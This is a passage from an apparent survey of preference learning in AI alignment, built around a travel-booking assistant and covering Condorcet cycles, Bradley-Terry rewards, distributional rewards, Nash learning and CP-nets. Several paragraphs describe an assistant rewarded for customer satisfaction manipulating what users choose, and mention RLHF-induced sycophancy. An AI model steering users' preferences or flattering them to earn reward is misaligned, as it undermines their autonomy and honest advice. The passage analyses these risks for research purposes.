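So far we have assumed that the traveller's values existed before the assistant asked about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose. In their account, a person first evaluates the options separately on attributes such as price and beauty. The person then weighs these evaluations against each other, in a way that depends on the context and may leave some options unranked, and finally decides.

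The traveller might choose Lisbon if the assistant describes the prices first, and Barcelona if it describes the buildings first. Both answers are sincere. A CP-net learner treats one of them as a mistake, while a GAI utility or neural model fitted to both ends up somewhere between them. Asking again and taking the majority answer doesn't help, because the traveller gives the same answer whenever the descriptions come in the same order. The problem also affects methods that choose questions by expected value of information or minimax regret, since they assume that a question reveals a preference without changing it.

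*Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if the only goal is to satisfy the preferences people express, a system that respects their choices looks the same as one that gets their approval by changing what they want. For example, if hearing prices first makes customers more likely to choose Lisbon, an assistant rewarded for satisfied customers could mention prices first whenever flights to Lisbon are easier to book.

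Preventing all influence would also prevent useful advice. Wang argues that people often resolve hard choices by deliberating, and that a good adviser helps them do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an assistant could sometimes aim for what a person would prefer with more information or more thought. That works if the traveller was wrong about hotel prices, but not if their values themselves have changed, because neither the old values nor the new ones are better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

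### Norms that are not preferences

Suppose the airline cancels the traveller's flight, and they angrily ask the assistant to write an abusive message to the employee who told them. They do prefer to send it, at least for now, but a good assistant might try to talk them out of it or refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use cases like this to argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They call the usual view preferentist. For a system that serves one person, this view combines three assumptions:

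- People act roughly as if they were maximizing a utility function.
- Rational agents should maximize expected utility.
- The system should satisfy that person's preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly object that preferences derive from reasons, such as honesty or concern for a friend, which a ranking doesn't record. Without those reasons, a system can't work out how the person would want it to extend the ranking to new situations, or whether the preference is acceptable. The researchers propose that AI systems instead follow norms that suit their role, and that the people affected should agree on these norms. A good assistant would respect the user's values and other people's, and wouldn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice.

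They think a single reward can be adequate for some tasks, such as travel planning, because people usually know how to weigh time against comfort. They see a greater danger in a capable system that adds up rewards across many tasks, since it could get more reward by persuading users to ask for things that are easy to provide.

They also observe that much of the data isn't about preferences. Labellers usually judge how well a response meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, not which response they would like for themselves. A traveller might enjoy a pirated guidebook and still judge that an assistant shouldn't supply it, so the answer depends on which question the developer asks. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labellers' judgments: extending the developer's own judgments, providing evidence about some fact, or carrying authority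 of their own. A dataset of chosen and rejected responses looks the same in all three cases.

Other researchers share at least part of the criticism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which builds on it in a review of 94 papers, says the dominant approach in the field is to use preferences in place of values. *Position* (2026) also rejects the idea that alignment means matching preferences, and cites evidence that training on human feedback often makes models sycophantic.

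Wang replies that norms don't avoid hard choices, because the norms for a role can conflict without any correct way to weigh them. Wang also expects preferences to remain important, because data about them are abundant and the alternatives are less democratic, since they rely more on experts. Wang is right about hard choices, but norms are still needed because they can rule out the abusive message even if they don't settle the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona.

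Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, defends comparison-based methods more directly. Political philosophers disagree about whether we need a theory of a perfectly just society before we can make the actual one fairer. Pattison thinks we don't, and argues that comparing responses and correcting obvious harms can improve AI systems without a complete theory of what is good. This is a good answer to the complaint that training on comparisons lacks fixed principles, but a less convincing one to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' point about reasons, since a record of which response was better doesn't include the reason it was better.

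The criticism is more about what developers put into a representation than about its form. A CP-net, a GAI utility or a neural model can rank outcomes by how well they meet a norm, as in the proposals for ethical CP-nets. But the norm then works like any other preference. In a utility, high enough scores on other attributes can outweigh it unless it has strict priority, and none of the three representations records that the norm should still apply when the traveller wants something else.

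The table compares how the three representations handle each kind of value:

| Kind of value | CP-net | GAI utility | Neural reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods a person can't rank | can leave them open, but doesn't show why, and ignores large improvements too | can't state it; a set of utilities can | can't state it; several models can, but they may disagree for other reasons |
| Strict priority | can't state it in general; a lexicographic tree can | can state it for finitely many certain outcomes, with steeply growing weights | can state it for finitely many certain outcomes, but is unlikely to learn it from swaps |
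| Interaction among all $n$ yes-or-no attributes | can state the order of swaps, with up to $2^{n-1}$ rows for one attribute, but not the value of the whole | can state it, with $2^n$ entries | can state it, but is unlikely to learn it from random comparisons |
| Unlisted attributes | can't state them | can't state them | may respond to them without anyone knowing |
| Choices that depend on the other options | only if an attribute describes those options | only if an attribute describes those options | can state them if the prompt lists the options, but can't learn them if labellers see only pairs |
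| Preferences formed during questioning | records an answer as if it were fixed | fits one utility to all the answers | fits one reward to all the answers |
| Norms | can rank outcomes by a norm, but not record why it applies | can give a norm points, which other points may outweigh | can learn labellers' standards, but doesn't separate them from preferences |

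## What happens when the judgments of many people are pooled?

Developers usually fit one reward model to comparisons from many people. Even if a reward could represent each person's ranking exactly, there may be no reward that fits all of them together. Suppose an assistant serves three equally large groups of travellers, who choose between a night train with a bed, a day train with a seat and a day flight with a seat:

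- Sleepers like the night train best, then the day train, then the flight.
- Day travellers like the day train best, then the flight, then the night train.
- Flyers like the flight best, then the night train, then the day train.

Two thirds of the travellers prefer the night train to the day train, two thirds prefer the day train to the flight, and two thirds prefer the flight to the night train. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers each option to the next and the last option to the first.

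Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two rewards is the log-odds of the choice, which for two thirds is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The rewards would therefore have to satisfy

$$(r_{\text{night}} - r_{\text{day}}) + (r_{\text{day}} - r_{\text{flight}}) + (r_{\text{flight}} - r_{\text{night}}) = 3\log 2 \approx 2.08.$$

But each reward is added once and subtracted once, so the left side is zero. The best-fitting model gives all three trips the same reward, so in every comparison it gives each trip a 50% chance of being preferred.

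### Richer descriptions can expose cycles

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask how a reward model's embedding, the vector it computes from a response, affects the fit to pooled comparisons. They measure the excess loss, which is how much worse the model predicts than someone who knows what share of people prefer each response in every pair. They prove that it splits exactly into two terms:

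$$\text{excess loss} = E\big[D(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + E\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

Here $\bar p$ is the true share, $\tilde p$ is its average over all pairs with the same embedding, and $\sigma(\Delta r)$ is the model's prediction. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The first term is the information lost in the embedding. The second is the error that remains when a single reward is fitted to the averaged shares.

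Suppose an embedding records only whether a trip is by train or plane. The two trains then get the same reward. One third of people prefer the night train to the flight and two thirds prefer the day train to it, so trains and flights appear to tie. A constant reward fits this tie perfectly, and all the loss comes from discarded information. An embedding that distinguishes all three trips discards nothing, but it exposes the cycle:

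| Embedding | Discarded information | Disagreement that no reward fits | Total per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train or plane | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| All three trips | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

In general, a richer embedding averages over fewer pairs, which lowers the first term. It can raise the second term by separating responses whose average had hidden a cycle. Dong and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for an embedding with $d$ dimensions:

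$$\text{excess loss} \ge 2e_d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar P_d^{\delta}$$

The error $e_d$ is the mean squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p$. $\bar P_d^{\delta}$ is a weighted probability that three random responses form a cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least $\delta$. The log-odds of such a majority is $\ell_\delta$. As $d$ grows, $e_d$ can't rise and a lower bound on $\bar P_d^{\delta}$ can't fall, although $\bar P_d^{\delta}$ itself might fall.

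The bound assumes that each person has a utility and makes logistic errors. The result about growing $d$ also requires each richer embedding to keep every distinction the poorer one makes. Finally, the model's predictions must be no more extreme than the averaged shares. This last condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild, forces two responses to have equal rewards whenever people are evenly split between them, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that.

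Tests of the result used synthetic data, joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). As the embedding grew, the first term fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

Despite that last finding, cycles alone don't make a richer embedding worse. If a richer embedding keeps all the old distinctions, a reward based on it can still score every response as before, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. The embeddings in the synthetic test were built this way, so any rise there must come from how the rewards were fitted, for example from stopping training too early. Real training is imperfect too, so the pattern may still matter in practice.

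Developers usually train the embedding and the reward together, and the improved language model then supplies new responses to compare. Dong and colleagues prove that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next. In their model, the process can settle only when every response the system still produces has the same reward. In a ten-round simulation, the total loss rose. However, their update omits standard training's penalty for moving away from the original language model. With that penalty, the process could settle at a reward that still ranks responses.

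### How common are cycles?

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that a reward rank responses as the majority does. It need not match the size of each majority. Without ties, such a reward exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. For three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings produce a cycle.

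If people rank responses at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. When three people rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. A set of 300 responses can be split into 100 separate triples, so the chance that at least one of them is cyclic is $1 - (17/18)^{100}$, or 99.7%. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of a cycle also approaches one exponentially when some responses are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits. As Dong and colleagues describe the result, the number of responses has to grow, but the number of people does not.

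Real people agree more than random rankings do. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had two panels of five professional designers rank graphics from four image generators on various criteria. They also drew groups of five people and four items from older datasets, and counted how often the majority preferences contained a cycle:

| Rankings | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Random | 21.1% |
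| Films | 14.6% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Quality of generated images | 6.0% |
| Graphic design, nine criteria | 6.2% to 15.0% |

No individual designer's comparisons contained a cycle, so the cycles in the design data came from pooling. Some of them would probably disappear with a sample larger than five people. A cycle does little harm if it involves only poor responses. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a majority prefers a fourth response to each of them.

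Pooling separate criteria can also produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy and running time as votes on language models and found a cycle in 51 of 57 subjects of a knowledge test.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues conclude from the low cycle rates that the designers share a weak common ranking and don't belong to factions with incompatible tastes. They therefore expect one pooled model to work better than several specialized ones. But a low cycle rate can't rule out two factions. If each faction has a fixed ranking, the majority always follows the larger faction's ranking, so there is never a cycle.

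### The voting rule inside a reward model

A pooled reward can be misleading even without a cycle. Suppose 60% of the travellers are sleepers and the other 40% are day travellers. A majority prefers the night train to each of the other trips, but a reward model trained equally on all three pairs gives the day train the highest reward. It predicts that 58% of people prefer the day train to the night train, when only 40% do.

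*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains why. With unlimited comparisons of random pairs, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer an option to each alternative, averaged across the alternatives. The night train wins 60% of comparisons against each rival, so its average is 60%. The day train wins 40% against the night train and 100% against the flight, an average of 70%. Without the flight in the data, which is nobody's first choice, the night train would have had the higher reward.

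The day train may well be the better compromise, since it is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of people rank the night train last. But the developer never chose this rule, and people can exploit it. If the sleepers claimed to like the day train least, its average would fall to 40% and the night train would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's answers but isn't part of the model's input. Here it is the group a traveller belongs to, but it can also be a labeller's mood or whether they were judging helpfulness or harmlessness. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of customers lose one point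 from reading about the grant and 20% gain ten, mentioning it gains customers 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out.

If hidden context only adds random variation of the same kind to every option, the reward still ranks options by average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, however many there are. To recover it reliably, the chatbot's developers would need to know how much the grant matters to each student, or at least which students gave which answers.

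### A distribution instead of one reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of rewards for each response. One version learns a mean and a variance, and another learns the probability of each of several reward levels. Developers can take a wide distribution as a sign that people disagree about a response or judged it by different standards.

They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which labellers had judged by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They also collected pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often each model preferred the harmful one. The cautious version in the table judges a response by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of its average:

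| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution over levels, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution over levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions also revealed the hidden context. The responses themselves explained 63% of the variation in reward in the helpfulness data and 53% in the harmlessness data, but only 41% in the combined data.

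The improvement on jailbreaks comes from the caution, since the average of the same distributions did worse than the standard model. But caution lowers accuracy on helpfulness by two points, and it is the wrong response to some disagreements. In the Pell Grant example, it would count the point that most students lose and ignore the ten points that the others gain. The version with a mean and a variance also can't represent a Condorcet cycle, because it always predicts that a majority prefers the response with the higher mean.

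### Comparing responses without a reward

A model can instead compare two responses and predict what share of people would prefer the first. This can represent any cycle, but then no response has the highest score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice of response as a game between two language models, each trying to give the response that people prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a way of responding that people prefer to any alternative at least half the time.

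With three equal groups of travellers, the equilibrium books the night train, the day train and the flight a third of the time each. These shares change gradually with the population. If sleepers make up 34% and the other groups 33% each, the equilibrium books the night train 34% of the time, the day train 32% and the flight 34%. A system that maximizes the reward would instead book everyone on the night train, and would switch everyone to the day train if day travellers were the group with 34%.

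This variety protects minorities only when no option beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that if a majority prefers one response to every alternative, the equilibrium always gives that response. So the chatbot would still leave out the Pell Grant, and with 60% sleepers and 40% day travellers, the assistant would book everyone on the night train, which the day travellers like least.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarizing online posts, with a language model as the judge. In 59.8% of comparisons, the judge chose their best version over a model trained on an ordinary reward. A version trained only to beat the original language model won 14.8% of its comparisons with the reward-trained model, so the choice of training opponent matters a lot. Munos and colleagues say the experiment illustrates the method and doesn't show that it is better. *Towards General Preference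 Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to image generators.

Comparing every pair is expensive, since 100 responses form 4,950 pairs, and the prediction can depend on which response comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, solve both problems by giving each response a short vector. In two dimensions, the log-odds of preferring response $i$ with vector $(a_i, b_i)$ to response $j$ are

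$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Swapping the responses changes only the sign of the result. If $b$ is always 1, the formula reduces to $a_i - a_j$, the Bradley-Terry model. Three vectors of length about 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, represent the travellers' cycle exactly. The network processes each response only once, so comparing 100 responses takes 100 runs, followed by simple arithmetic.

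Zhang and colleagues constructed cycles of preferences from existing ratings. Their model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. A reward can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the best possible score for a Bradley-Terry model was about 67%. The result confirms that the vectors in Zhang and colleagues' model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show how often people's preferences form them.

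The model also raised the average score on RewardBench from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. RewardBench compares two responses at a time, and two responses can't form a cycle, so the gain probably has another cause.

After the last round of training, the language models trained with these scores won more comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo than models trained with a Bradley-Terry reward, but fewer after correcting for response length. In one case, the raw win rate rose from 38.6% to 41.5% while the average response grew from 1,969 to 3,249 tokens (words or parts of words).

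### A reward for each person

Learning a separate reward for each person removes the travellers' cycle, and could let a chatbot mention the Pell Grant only to students who need it. But it is hard to get enough comparisons from each person. For summaries of online posts, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used 100 or 150 comparisons from each known user and 50 from each new one. A booking site's customers are unlikely to answer that many questions.

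A shared model can reduce this effort by learning what people have in common and adapting to each user. The simplest way to adapt it is to include the user's past choices in the prompt. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained this way learn from those choices. They swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in the history so that it described a user with the opposite tastes. On average, the models left 86% of their originally correct predictions unchanged.

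The models did use the history. Including it raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models relied on other clues, such as the topics of the user's earlier questions. A model might then offer a night train to a traveller who had always rejected them, because the history mentioned them so often.

One alternative adjusts a small set of the network's weights for each user. Each of the user's past comparisons changes these weights so that responses resembling the chosen one score higher and those resembling the rejected one score lower. This improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods. It also avoids retraining a model for each person, which takes extra computation and can fit a few answers too closely.

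Separate rewards don't help when one decision has to serve everyone. If three people travel together and one prefers to go overnight, another by day and the third by plane, the assistant still has to combine their preferences.

### Combining CP-nets

Rossi, Venable and Walsh proposed in 2004 to keep a separate CP-net for each person and use it to cast that person's vote on outcomes. Suppose one person, the sleeper, has the traveller's original CP-net, and another, the flyer, has the same CP-net except that the flyer prefers the plane to the train. For six of the eight trips, there is another trip that both people prefer. The other two are the night train with a bed, which is the sleeper's favourite, and the day flight with a seat, which is the flyer's.

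A reward model trained on the same comparisons from both people would score these two trips equally, so nobody could tell from the scores whether they were indifferent or firmly disagreed. The CP-nets show that they disagree only in the row for transport, so the assistant can identify what they have to settle. The method by Labernia, Yger and colleagues loses this advantage because it learns one CP-net for a whole group.

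An outcome is Pareto optimal if there is no other outcome that everyone prefers to it. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) proves that such an outcome always exists. If the CP-nets have no cycles, finding one is easy. The forward sweep finds any one person's favourite outcome, which is Pareto optimal because that person prefers nothing else to it, but this method ignores everyone else's preferences.

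Judging a proposed compromise is harder. Deciding whether everyone prefers one outcome to another is NP-complete, since it can require a dominance test for each person. Checking whether an outcome is Pareto optimal is co-NP-complete, which is similarly hard. Majority voting can settle disagreements that a unanimity rule cannot, but it can recreate the cycle, because three acyclic CP-nets can imply the rankings of the sleepers, the day travellers and the flyers.
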